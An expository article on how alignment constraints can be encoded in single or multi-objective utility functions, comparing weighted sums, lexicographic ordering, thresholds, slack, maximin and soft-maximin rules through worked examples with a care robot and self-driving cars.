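# Single and multi-objective utility functions for agents that must respect alignment constraints

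## Utility maximisation and alignment constraints

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when the results of an action are uncertain. An agent that follows it assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome, weights each utility by the probability of that outcome, and takes the action with the highest average. Economists and philosophers developed the theory for people, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) adopted it to design software agents. Designers usually want more from such an agent than success at its main task. A warehouse robot should move boxes, but it should also keep clear of the staff and stop when someone presses the off switch. Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) argued in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* that the usual design, which maximises a single utility, gives too little support for such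 requirements. They proposed an agent that has several utilities and chooses among its actions by a non-linear rule. Whether they are right depends in part on what a single utility function can represent.

### Expected utility

A utility function, written U, assigns a real number to each outcome, and a higher number means a better outcome. In AI the outcome is often the state of the world after the agent has acted. If s is the present state, a an action and s′ a state that may follow, then P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that a leads from s to s′. The expected utility of a is the sum of the utilities of all the states that may follow, each multiplied by its probability. The choice rule is

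argmaxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) U(s′)

where argmax means "the action that makes the sum largest". An agent that obeys this rule is an expected utility maximiser (MEU, for maximum expected utility, in the 2018 paper).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. She assigns a utility of 10 to a dry walk with her hands free, 5 to a dry walk with an umbrella, and 0 to a soaking. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. If her utilities were instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes would be ranked in the same order, but taking the umbrella would be worth 4 and leaving it 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she would leave it. Her choice therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities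 as well as their order. It would stay the same if she doubled all her utilities or added 7 to each, because the zero point and the unit are arbitrary.

Most decision theorists today treat utilities as a measure of preference, so they do not have to stand for money or pleasure. The standard way to find them is to ask about gambles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates with holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, so Cardiff gets a utility of 1 and Amsterdam gets 0. If this person is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

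### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The holiday method assumes that people value a lottery, meaning any option with known probabilities for its outcomes, at its average utility. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern removed that assumption by starting from preferences alone. They proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries meet four conditions, or axioms, if and only if the agent can be described as maximising the expected value of some utility function. The four axioms are as follows.

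Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or considers them equally good. This is a modest demand when the options are two investment portfolios, but a much stronger one when the choice is between teaching two more people to read and helping two more people reach the age of sixty, because a thoughtful person may have no ranking of those.

Under transitivity, if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. A car buyer could break this axiom by comparing the first pair of cars on speed, the next pair on safety and the last pair on looks, and so end up preferring each car to another in a circle. (A well-known defence of the axiom is that a trader could drain such a buyer of money, one swap at a time.)

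Continuity requires that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is then so bad that a small enough chance of it could never be worth taking. Many people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a tiny chance of death, even though they say they would accept no chance of death for $10. The axiom matters for alignment because it rules out absolute priorities. An agent violates continuity if it would give up any gain at its task, however large, to avoid even the smallest chance of harming someone.

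The remaining axiom, independence, requires the agent to ignore whatever two lotteries have in common. A person who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer "tea on heads, water on tails" to "coffee on heads, water on tails". The economist Maurice Allais found a case in which many people violate this axiom. In one version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the certain money. In the second choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and the options are $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34, or nothing on ticket 1 and $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34. Many of the same people now take the gamble. The two choices differ only in tickets 35 to 100, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under both options, so no utility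 function over the sums of money yields both answers.

The theorem implies only that a utility function can represent the agent's preferences, not that the agent stores or calculates one. It also puts no limit on what the agent cares about. The outcomes that the function ranks can include injuries to other people, broken promises and disobeyed orders, as well as success at the agent's task. Difficulties arise when a requirement on the agent conflicts with one of the axioms, or when nobody can write down the utility function, even though the theorem guarantees that one exists.

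### Sequences of choices and several rewards

The walker decides once, but most AI agents act repeatedly, and each action changes what they can do next. The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a probability for each starting state, and a numerical reward that the agent receives at every step. A policy is a rule that gives the agent an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

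We judge a policy by its return, which is the sum of the rewards it brings, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that comes two steps later adds 8.1. Because chance may affect both the transitions and the agent's actions, the value of a policy is its expected return. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which agents learn good policies from such rewards by trial and error. As *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, a single reward puts all policies in one total order, so any two can be compared.

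Reward and utility differ, though writers often use the words interchangeably. A utility function can score a whole sequence of events. The reward in an MDP is normally a Markov reward, which depends on the current state and action, and in some definitions the next state, but not on earlier events. A return accumulates these rewards step by step, so it is a special kind of utility.

In the multi-objective form of the model, the agent receives one reward per objective at each step. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir whose operators want electricity, water for irrigation and a low risk of floods. The value of a policy is then a vector utility, a list with one number per objective, and the agent keeps these numbers separate until it chooses.

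Lists are harder to rank than numbers. Suppose, with invented figures, that three policies for the reservoir score as follows on power and flood safety: A gets (9, 3), B gets (5, 6) and C gets (4, 5). B beats C on both counts, so nobody who wants power and safety has a reason to pick C. Between A and B the figures alone settle nothing. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

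Vᵢ(B) ≥ Vᵢ(C) for every objective i, and Vᵢ(B) > Vᵢ(C) for some i

The policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front, which here contains A and B. (Some papers, including *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), call these policies the Pareto set and use "front" for their scores.) In realistic problems the front can be very large, sometimes infinite.

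To choose a policy from the front, the agent needs an aggregation rule, which turns the vectors into a ranking. The simplest is the weighted sum. With equal weights of 0.5, A scores 6 and B scores 5.5, so A wins. With weights of 0.3 on power and 0.7 on safety, A scores 4.8 and B scores 5.7, so B wins. A non-linear rule might instead exclude policies with a safety score below 5 and choose the one with the most power from the rest, which is B. Hayes and colleagues call a function that turns the vector into one number a "utility function" or "scalarisation function". This function is applied to the values of the separate objectives, whereas the walker's U is applied directly to outcomes. An agent that ranks its options by applying an aggregation rule to a vector utility is a multi-objective maximiser, called a MOMEU agent in the 2018 paper.

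### From a rule of conduct to a utility

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) gives the common description of AI alignment as the challenge of making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. It adds that the word means little without specifying for whom the system is aligned, to what degree and by what standard. An alignment constraint is one part of such a standard, a requirement on behaviour, such as avoiding harm or accepting shutdown, that should hold while the agent pursues its main task.

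Alignment constraints can come from ethical, legal or safety-based frameworks. Vamplew and colleagues found that all of these require whoever applies them to consider several factors that may conflict. For example, a doctor's duty to be truthful conflicts with her duty to spare her patient distress when the truth is distressing. The law protects both privacy and public safety, which conflict in a police search. In engineering, a robot that must never knock anything over will work slowly or not at all.

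The 2018 paper also concedes to the standard view that all these frameworks can be written as utility functions. For example, a designer could represent a ban on lying by assigning a utility of −1000, an arbitrary figure, to any outcome in which the agent has told a lie, and 0 to every other outcome. This is a complete utility function for honesty, and the expected utility formula applies to it as it does in the umbrella example. An action with a 1 per cent chance of ending in a lie has an expected honesty utility of −10. The utility of the main task and the honesty utility together form a vector with two entries. An action that scores (12, −10) is better for the task but worse for honesty than one that scores (5, 0), so both lie on the Pareto front of the pair.

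Alignment clearly involves several factors, but that alone does not show that an agent must keep them separate. The walker with the umbrella also cared about two things, staying dry and having her hands free, and one number per outcome served her well enough. Hayes and colleagues, who favour the multi-objective approach, accept that a known function from vectors to numbers gives a total order of policies and turns the problem back into a single-objective one. They favour multiple objectives because this step is sometimes impossible, infeasible or undesirable. The designers may not know the function in advance, or the people affected may disagree about it. The function may also be non-linear, in which case the combined scores no longer add up from step to step in the way many learning methods require. The argument of Vamplew and colleagues therefore has to depend on how one number combines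 the factors, not merely on there being several.

Decision analysts dealt with multiple objectives long before AI researchers did. The mathematician Peter Fishburn, whose *Utility Theory for Decision Making* appeared in 1970, helped develop the theory of utility for outcomes with several attributes. Raiffa and Keeney (1975) circulated a book manuscript on the practical side of the subject, *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*. A later edition, *Decisions with multiple objectives* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1993), describes how a confused decision maker can systematically probe his own feelings about the trade-offs he faces. Analysts in this school typically start with many objectives and use the client's answers to combine them into one utility function. Vamplew and colleagues also start with many objectives, but leave the utilities as a vector.

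### Three claims about limits

Critics of the single number make three different claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

The most modest objection is that an agent maximising a weighted sum of objectives may be unable to reach some options on the Pareto front, whatever fixed weights it uses. Weighted sums cover only the convex parts of the front (roughly, those that bulge outwards). This objection applies to only one aggregation rule. A designer can answer it by combining the objectives in each outcome with a non-linear formula, which still gives one number per outcome and so is still a single utility function.

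*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines whether a single Markov reward can express three classes of task: those with several objectives, those that require sensitivity to risk, and "modal" tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. The paper derives the exact conditions under which a single Markov reward can express a task, and finds that most tasks in each class fail them. These limits do not necessarily apply to a utility function over whole histories, which is less restricted than a Markov reward because it can take account of the order of events.

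The strongest claim is that any single utility function is limited, however it is constructed. Anyone who makes this claim has to reject at least one of the four axioms, either as a requirement of rationality or as a sensible specification for a machine. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes it. The paper argues that most alignment research assumes a utility or reward function can represent human preferences, and so neglects the possibility that some human values are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. It also denies that a rational agent must maximise expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists incommensurable goods as one of four major challenges to expected utility theory, along with infinite value, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. If no single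 utility function can represent an agent's preferences, then no weighted sum of utilities or Markov reward can either, because each is a particular kind of utility function. However, preferences that a weighted sum or Markov reward cannot represent may still be representable by another utility function.

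## Adding constraints to a single weighted utility

The simplest way to give an expected utility maximiser an alignment constraint is to add a term to its utility function, and the 2018 paper starts from this design. If U_P is the utility of the agent's primary task, and U_A1, U_A2 and so on are the utilities of the separate alignment constraints, the agent maximises

U = U_P + ΣU_Ai

For a self-driving car, U_P might reward reaching the destination, while one alignment term penalises crashes and another penalises traffic offences. The car has no other safety instructions, so its behaviour depends on how large the penalties are relative to the reward for arriving.

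### The problem of scale

According to the paper, the designer can make the penalty for a crash too large or too small. If it is too large, the car never starts, because staying parked is the only way to avoid all risk. If it is too small, the task outweighs the constraint and the car drives dangerously.

Suppose, with invented figures, that arriving is worth 1, staying parked 0 and crashing −K, where K is the crash penalty, and that a trip ends in a crash with probability q. The expected utility of driving is (1 − q) − qK, so the car sets off only if K is below (1 − q)/q. A careful car that crashes once in 10,000 trips will drive if K is below 9,999, so a penalty of 20,000 keeps it parked. With a penalty of 10, even a car that crashes on one trip in twelve will set off.

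Published research on cars that learn to drive tends towards penalties that are too small. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined nine reward functions closely enough to compare two cars, one that stays parked and one that crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the higher total to the crash. For the two that preferred the parked car, they calculated how often a car could crash before driving became no better than not driving at all. Neither function demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American of 16 or 17, and the stricter of the two would approve a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards hardly apply.)

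The reason for such leniency is that a car that is still learning crashes often. Under a heavy penalty, it correctly learns that it is not safe enough to drive, so it stops moving and gets no more practice. Knox and colleagues suggest that designers fix the true penalty at the level they want on real roads, begin training with a smaller one, and raise it as the car improves. A car that never starts does not always have a faulty utility function, since a car that crashes on one trip in twelve ought to stay parked. The penalty is too large only if it also stops a car that drives safely enough, and nobody can judge that without knowing the true penalty.

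Developers of language models meet the same difficulty when they train a model on several rewards at once, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. According to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), most such studies combine the rewards into one number. A training method called GDPO normalises each reward's "advantage", which measures how much better a response did than expected, before adding the results together. This prevents a reward that runs into the hundreds from dominating one that runs from 0 to 1. Designers must still decide how much each reward should matter, because normalising gives a reward for neat style the same spread as a reward for avoiding harm, and few designers would want the two to count equally.

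### Choosing the weights

The usual remedy is to multiply each term by a weight, which turns the plain sum into a weighted sum:

U = w_P U_P + Σ wᵢU_Ai

The weights convert the units of one objective into those of another and set how much each objective matters. A designer could in principle do both by rescaling the original terms, so the formula makes the problem of scale explicit but doesn't solve it.

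In practice, designers find weights by trial and error. All eight research teams that described their driving rewards to Knox and colleagues had written down a linear formula, then adjusted its weights or attributes by hand until the car drove acceptably. Weights chosen this way suit the learning algorithm and length of training the team used, and nobody knows how they will perform elsewhere. Hayes and colleagues call the procedure a "semi-blind manual process" because the designer sees only the behaviour that the attempted weights produce, so the first acceptable result may be far from the best. Their example is a controller for a wet clutch, which should engage both quickly and smoothly. One team trained it with a single reward and got acceptable results, but a later team found better controllers by trying several utility functions.

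Weights are also a poor guide to outcomes. Doubling the weight on electricity in a power system need not double the electricity, or even increase it by much. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, examined why evenly spaced weights produce unevenly spaced points on the Pareto front. Many weight settings may yield nearly the same policy, while a small change elsewhere may skip a long stretch of the front. *SURF* (2026) treats this unevenness as a bias that can be corrected. It still reduces the objectives to one number, but chooses the weights so that repeated runs cover the front evenly.

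An even spread is useful to people who want to see the alternatives before they decide, as most people probably should. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, consider a new train line that would speed up a city's transport but block a beautiful view. To set the weights in advance, planners have to say how many minutes of travel the view is worth. That hypothetical trade-off is much harder to judge than a choice between finished plans. Setting the weights is even harder for a committee whose members want different things.

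These difficulties all concern finding the right weights, so a designer who already knew the weights would avoid them. The 2018 paper's strongest argument against weighted sums is that sometimes no right weights exist.

### When no weights work

The paper's example is a care robot with five possible actions, which differ in how well they serve two objectives, compliance and autonomy. Suppose compliance measures how fully the patient follows her treatment, and autonomy measures how much she makes her own decisions. The paper plots the actions as points without stating their values, so the coordinates in this table are illustrative. The last three columns give each action's weighted sum, with weight w on compliance and 1 − w on autonomy.

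| Action | Compliance | Autonomy | w = 0.6 | w = 2/3 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.667 | 0.70 |
| a2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.667 | 0.65 |
| a3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.633 | 0.63 |
| a4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.633 | 0.64 |
| a5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.633 | 0.65 |

No action dominates another, so all five are on the Pareto front. A designer might well want a4, which gives the patient a fair amount of both. The weighted sum never selects a4 or any other compromise between the two extremes, a1 and a2. For any w below 2/3 the robot chooses a2, for any w above 2/3 it chooses a1, and at exactly 2/3 those two tie and the other three score lower.

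The straight line from a1 to a2 passes through (0.7, 0.6), directly above a4. A weighted sum gives every point on that line a score between those of a1 and a2, so no point on it can score higher than the better of the two. Because a4 has the same compliance as (0.7, 0.6) but less autonomy, it scores lower than that point, and therefore lower than the better of a1 and a2, whenever autonomy has any weight. If autonomy has no weight, a1 scores highest. The same reasoning excludes a3, which lies below (0.6, 0.8), and a5, which lies below (0.8, 0.4).

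Das and Dennis gave a geometric argument for the general result. Options with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line (or, with more objectives, a flat surface), and maximising the sum amounts to sliding that line outwards until it touches the last available point. Where the front bulges outwards, the line can touch any part of it, given the right slope. Where the front is hollow, or concave, the line touches only the two edges of the hollow and never the points inside it. A robot that picked a1 with probability 0.4 and a2 with probability 0.6 would reach (0.7, 0.6) on average, although on any one day the patient would get one of the extremes.

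Hollow fronts also occur outside ethics. Roijers and colleagues describe a mining company with one site for each of two minerals and a third site that has both, but less in total. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it keeps two sets of clients reasonably happy, but if it lies in a hollow, no pair of mineral prices will give it the highest total value. The 2018 paper relies on earlier work by some of the same researchers, *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues, 2008). That paper argued that learning systems should produce a set of solutions that approximates the front, because the common technique of combining the objectives is fundamentally limited in its ability to find it. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) compared several learning algorithms in environments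 with discrete actions, and reports that functions which combine objectives often struggle to approximate the front accurately. Weighted sums are still the usual choice because, as *GraphAllocBench* (2026) notes, they are simple.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) extends the argument to language models. Developers who combine rewards as R = Σwᵢrᵢ assume that a gain on one value can always make up for a loss on another, and the paper calls this assumption the "scalar fallacy". The name is too broad, because a scalar (a single number) need not come from a weighted sum.

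### A single utility that selects the compromise

Suppose the care robot instead has the utility function

U = 10 × min(autonomy, 0.5) + compliance

where min takes the smaller of the two values in the brackets. Autonomy counts heavily up to 0.5 and not at all beyond it. The scores are 1 for a1, 5.5 for a2, 5.6 for a3, 5.7 for a4 and 3.8 for a5, so the robot chooses a4. The figure of 10 hardly matters here, since any multiplier above 0.6 leads to the same choice. This robot is an ordinary expected utility maximiser with one utility function.

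The trick works generally. Suppose an aggregation rule f turns each vector of utilities into a real number. For any outcome o, a designer can define

U(o) = f(u₁(o), u₂(o), …)

and U will rank outcomes exactly as f does. When the agent knows what each action will lead to, then, any real-valued aggregation rule is itself a single utility function, and an agent with the vector and the rule will choose just as an agent with U would. The care-robot example therefore refutes weighted sums and nothing more. It does not show that the robot needs more than one utility.

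A designer can use the same formula for each case and change only the weights. The Tchebycheff function, which Roijers and colleagues discuss, measures how far each option falls short of an ideal point on each objective. It multiplies these shortfalls by weights and, apart from a tiny tie-breaking term, prefers the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With an ideal point of (1, 1) and weights of 0.6 on compliance and 0.4 on autonomy, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.2 for a4 and at least 0.24 for every other action, so a4 wins. Other weights select a3 or a5, and in general some set of weights will select any given point on the front. *GraphAllocBench* tested a smoothed version on resource allocation problems. On strongly hollow fronts, it was the most robust of the methods tested. In practice, a learning agent does not know the ideal point and has to estimate it as it learns.

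The equivalence holds only if the outcomes are certain and the rule produces real numbers. When outcomes are uncertain, it matters whether the agent averages before or after it applies the rule. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) say in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a lexicographic order cannot be represented by real numbers. That is true when the objectives vary continuously, but any ranking of five actions, lexicographic or not, can be written as the numbers 1 to 5.

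Researchers who favour multiple objectives mostly accept this. Roijers and colleagues base their survey on the premise that somebody always collapses the vector into a single utility before the agent acts, even if only in the user's head. *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?* (Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) also treats the user's utility as a single number, and argues for vectors because of the same practical difficulties that Hayes and colleagues raise.

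Defenders of the 2018 paper have a better reply, based on how the designer arrives at a utility function. To write 10 × min(autonomy, 0.5) + compliance, she had to measure autonomy and compliance separately and decide how much autonomy a patient needs before more compliance is worth having. She combined the two only at the end. Vamplew and colleagues argue in the 2021 paper that specifying several rewards will typically be easier than designing one that captures every factor of interest. The mathematics of utility does not contradict this claim, but they do not test it, and the advantage may be smaller than it looks. Knox and colleagues observe that someone who learns with several objectives usually still has to choose a utility function before the agent can act, and that most of their checks for faulty rewards also apply to that choice. The designer of a multi-objective care robot would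 still have to set the 0.5 threshold for autonomy.

### Prices on moral goods

Another objection is that moral and economic goods do not belong on one scale. Hayes and colleagues note that a single-objective design has to combine ethical factors with others, such as economic results, in a way that many people may find unacceptable. Vamplew and colleagues cite psychological research in which moral intuitions seem to come from several incommensurable values. In a weighted sum with weights of 0.7 on compliance and 0.3 on autonomy, the care robot treats one unit of autonomy as worth about 0.43 units of compliance, whether the patient has plenty of autonomy or almost none. It therefore chooses a1 and gives up the last of her autonomy for more compliance.

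One reply is that public bodies already set such prices. Government agencies use the value of a statistical life to weigh small reductions in the risk of death against money. Knox and colleagues report that the US Department of Transportation put it at $11.6 million in 2020, so removing a 1-in-100,000 risk of death is worth $116. Knox and colleagues propose a reward for self-driving cars that values every outcome in money, so the terms can be added without weights. Roijers and colleagues mention that planners could even price the lost view by how much the houses that used to have it fall in value.

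This works better for some goods than for others. The value of a statistical life applies to small risks, so it would be a poor guide to whether a robot may kill a known person for a large enough sum. Knox and colleagues could find no obvious way to convert the fines, lost time and prison time that result from breaking traffic laws into a common unit. House prices reflect what buyers will pay for a view, which may be a poor measure of what it meant to people who walked past it every day. Roijers and colleagues add that even when a price is available, stating one may be an inconvenient and unnatural way for people to express what they want.

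However, keeping the utilities in a vector does not remove the exchange rates between them. A multi-objective maximiser that prefers a4 to a3 has given up 0.2 of autonomy for 0.1 of compliance, whatever rule it used. One objection is that the exchange rate stays the same however little autonomy remains. This applies to weighted sums, but a single non-linear utility can avoid it. Under the formula that selects a4, a unit of autonomy is worth ten of compliance when autonomy is below 0.5 and nothing when it is above. Another objection is that moral goods should have no exchange rate at all. This applies equally to every multi-objective rule that lets a large enough gain elsewhere outweigh a moral loss. Only a rule that gives the moral good absolute priority avoids this second objection, and that rule violates the continuity axiom.

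## Choosing by a vector of utilities

A lexicographic order gives one objective absolute priority over the rest, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when they share the first. Vamplew and colleagues adopted a modified version in their 2018 proposal, and other researchers have suggested several alternatives. Under all of them, the agent calculates each action's expected utility for each objective before applying the rule.

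### Strict priority

Let A be the utility of an alignment constraint and P the utility of the main task. If the constraint comes first, option x ranks above option y when

A(x) > A(y), or A(x) = A(y) and P(x) > P(y)

The care robot's actions have compliance and autonomy scores of (1, 0) for a1, (0.5, 1) for a2, (0.6, 0.7) for a3, (0.7, 0.5) for a4 and (0.8, 0.3) for a5. If autonomy comes first, the robot chooses a2, and if compliance comes first, it chooses a1. A strict ranking of the two objectives therefore never selects the compromises a3, a4 and a5, and neither does a weighted sum.

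The rule removes the problem of scale. It compares autonomy only with autonomy and compliance only with compliance, so the designer can measure each in any unit and needs no exchange rate between them. No gain on the task, however large, can make up for a loss on the constraint.

The main objection to strict ranking is that lower objectives matter only when options tie on the top one, A, and exact ties almost never happen when utilities vary continuously. The agent therefore behaves almost as if A were its only objective. Suppose a hospital robot that ranks safety first can take medicine to a ward in five minutes with a collision risk of 1.00 in a million, or make a five-hour detour with a risk of 0.99 in a million. It will make the detour. Learning makes this worse because a learning agent's estimates contain random errors. Two equally safe routes will get slightly different safety estimates,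 and those errors will decide between them, whatever the delivery times.

The objection is weaker when the constraint can take only a few values. A robot that counts broken vases will find many plans that break none, and it can choose among those by how well they do the task. But if the robot considers the probability that a vase will break, its expected counts vary continuously and the ties disappear again.

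### A threshold on the constraint

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, offered a remedy that the 2018 paper takes up. The designer sets a threshold T, and gains on the constraint stop counting above it. Option x now ranks above option y when

min(A(x), T) > min(A(y), T), or the two are equal and P(x) > P(y)

When autonomy is the constraint and the threshold is 0.5, the care robot rejects a1 and a5, which give the patient less autonomy than that. It treats a2, a3 and a4 as tied on autonomy because each gives her at least 0.5. It then chooses a4, which has the most compliance of the three and is the compromise that no weighted sum could select. With a threshold of 0.7 it would choose a3, and with a threshold of 0.3 it would choose a5.

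This addresses the objection about ties by deliberately creating them. If the hospital accepts any collision risk below 2 in a million, both routes satisfy the constraint and the robot takes the five-minute one. The designer also states the requirement directly, as a level of autonomy or risk, instead of searching for weights that produce it.

The drawback is that the tradeoff between autonomy and compliance changes abruptly at the threshold. Below it, no gain in compliance can make up for lost autonomy. If a new estimate puts the autonomy of a4 at 0.499 instead of 0.5, the robot switches to a3 and gives up 0.1 of compliance for a difference that the patient would never notice. Above the threshold, extra autonomy carries no weight against compliance, so the robot would cut the patient's autonomy from full to 0.5 for the smallest gain in compliance.

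Some real requirements have a sharp threshold, such as a legal emissions limit, which a vehicle either meets or fails. Most people's concern for a patient's autonomy has no such threshold, so the designer has to choose a point on a smooth scale and accept that the agent will behave oddly near it.

A worse problem arises when no available action reaches the threshold. The rule then reduces to strict priority, so the agent tries to get as close to the threshold as it can and ignores its task. That may be right in an emergency, but if the threshold is even slightly too high, the agent will always behave this way.

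### A threshold on the task

The 2018 paper also considers a threshold on the utility of the main task. An agent that gains nothing from further success has less reason to take extreme measures, and safety researchers call such an agent a mild optimiser. The designer can combine both thresholds by having the agent compare options in three stages:

1. min(A, T_A), the constraint up to its threshold
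2. min(P, T_P), the task up to its threshold
3. A, the constraint without a limit

Suppose the care robot needs at least 0.5 for the patient's autonomy and 0.6 for her compliance. The first stage leaves a2, a3 and a4. The second removes a2, whose compliance is only 0.5. The third selects a3 because it gives the patient more autonomy than a4. Once the patient is following her treatment well enough, the robot chooses the remaining action that gives her the most control over her life.

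The order of the stages matters. If the task threshold came first, the robot would accept any loss of autonomy needed to reach compliance of 0.6, and would protect autonomy only afterwards. It would still choose a3 with the figures above, but if only a1 reached 0.6, it would choose a1 and leave the patient no autonomy.

A limit on the task does not by itself stop an agent from doing far more than the task requires. If an agent needs a hundred paperclips, a plan that makes a hundred and a plan that makes a billion are tied at the second stage. Only the third stage favours the smaller plan, and only if the constraint measures the harm the larger plan does.

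Uncertainty can also remove exact ties. Suppose the agent caps the number of paperclips at a hundred in each possible outcome and then takes the average. Any doubt about the count keeps that average slightly below a hundred, and each recount raises it a little, so the agent may keep counting forever. If it instead applies the cap to the average number of paperclips, it can make a few spare ones and stop.

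### Slack

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, relaxed the strict ranking in another way. For each objective, the designer sets a slack δ, the amount of it that the agent may give up for the sake of lower objectives. The agent finds the best attainable value of the first objective and keeps every option x for which

A(x) ≥ max A − δ

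It then looks for the best value of the second objective among these options, then does the same for each remaining objective in order. If autonomy comes first, a slack of 0.5 leaves a2, a3 and a4, and the robot chooses a4. With a slack of 0.3, only a2 and a3 remain, and the robot chooses a3.

In an MDP, small concessions add up over time, so the agent has to spread the slack δ over its decisions. Wray and his co-authors allow a loss of (1 − γ)δ at each step, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9 and δ is 1, the agent may give up 0.1 at every step, and its discounted losses add up to at most 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1.

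Like a threshold, slack answers the objection about ties by treating small differences as no difference. But slack is measured from the best available option, while a threshold is a fixed level. If a fire blocks the safe corridors and every remaining route exceeds the hospital's risk limit, a robot with a threshold takes the least risky route, however long it is. A robot with slack can still choose the fastest of the routes that are nearly as safe as the safest one. On an ordinary day, the robot with slack may reject a route that everyone considers safe enough because a much safer one exists.

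The robot's choice can still change abruptly at the edge of the slack, and that edge moves when the options change. With a slack of 0.3, the care robot prefers a3 when all five actions are available. If a2 becomes impossible, the best attainable autonomy falls from 1 to 0.7, a4 comes within the slack, and the robot switches to a4. Removing an action it was not going to choose has changed its choice between two others. An agent with a fixed ranking of options would not do this, and a designer who tests the robot on one set of options may be surprised by its behaviour on another.

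### Maximin and leximin

The rules so far require the designer to say which objective comes first. Maximin treats all objectives alike and chooses the option whose lowest score is highest:

argmaxₓ minᵢ uᵢ(x)

For the care robot's five actions, the lowest score of each is 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 respectively, so maximin selects a3. The rule suits goods that are useless without each other. In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) gives the example of shoes: extra right shoes are worth almost nothing to someone who has only one left shoe. A plain sum would work only if left and right shoes could replace each other.

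Maximin compares only the worst scores, so it ranks a2 and a4 equally. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on. It ranks a2, whose other score is 1, above a4, whose other score is 0.7. But exact ties are rare when scores are continuous, so leximin usually gives the same result as maximin. Both rules rank (0.50, 0.50) above (0.49, 1), and would still do so if the 1 were a million.

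They also bring back the problem of scale, because they compare scores across objectives. If the designer measures compliance out of 100 and leaves autonomy between 0 and 1, autonomy becomes the lower score for every action, and maximin selects a2. The designer has to decide which level of compliance is as bad as a given level of autonomy, which is the kind of judgement that strict ranking avoids.

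With many objectives, maximin can also stop an agent from doing anything. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, point out that every action may score below zero on some objective, so if doing nothing scores zero on all of them, the agent does nothing. They suggest the agent ask a person for help whenever its rule vetoes an action that a plain sum would have chosen and it has no other workable plan.

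### Sums of concave utilities

A softer approach is to transform each utility with a concave function, meaning one whose slope never increases, and add the results:

Σ f(uᵢ)

If f is curved so that each further unit of an objective counts for less than the one before, the agent gives more weight to the objectives that are going badly. Smith and colleagues call these rules soft maximin functions and propose four of them.

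| Function | What happens to a utility x |
|---|---|
| ELA (exponential loss aversion) | 1 − e⁻ˣ |
| LELA (linear-exponential loss aversion) | x + 1 − e⁻ˣ |
| SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion) | ln(x + 1) for gains, 1 − e⁻ˣ for losses |
| SEBA (squared error based alignment) | x for the task, −x² for constraints |

ELA and SFELLA treat losses identically but gains very differently. Under ELA, no gain counts for more than 1, however large. A loss of 0.7 on one objective counts for about −1.01, so it acts as a veto against any gain on a single other objective, even though ELA's formula has no explicit threshold.

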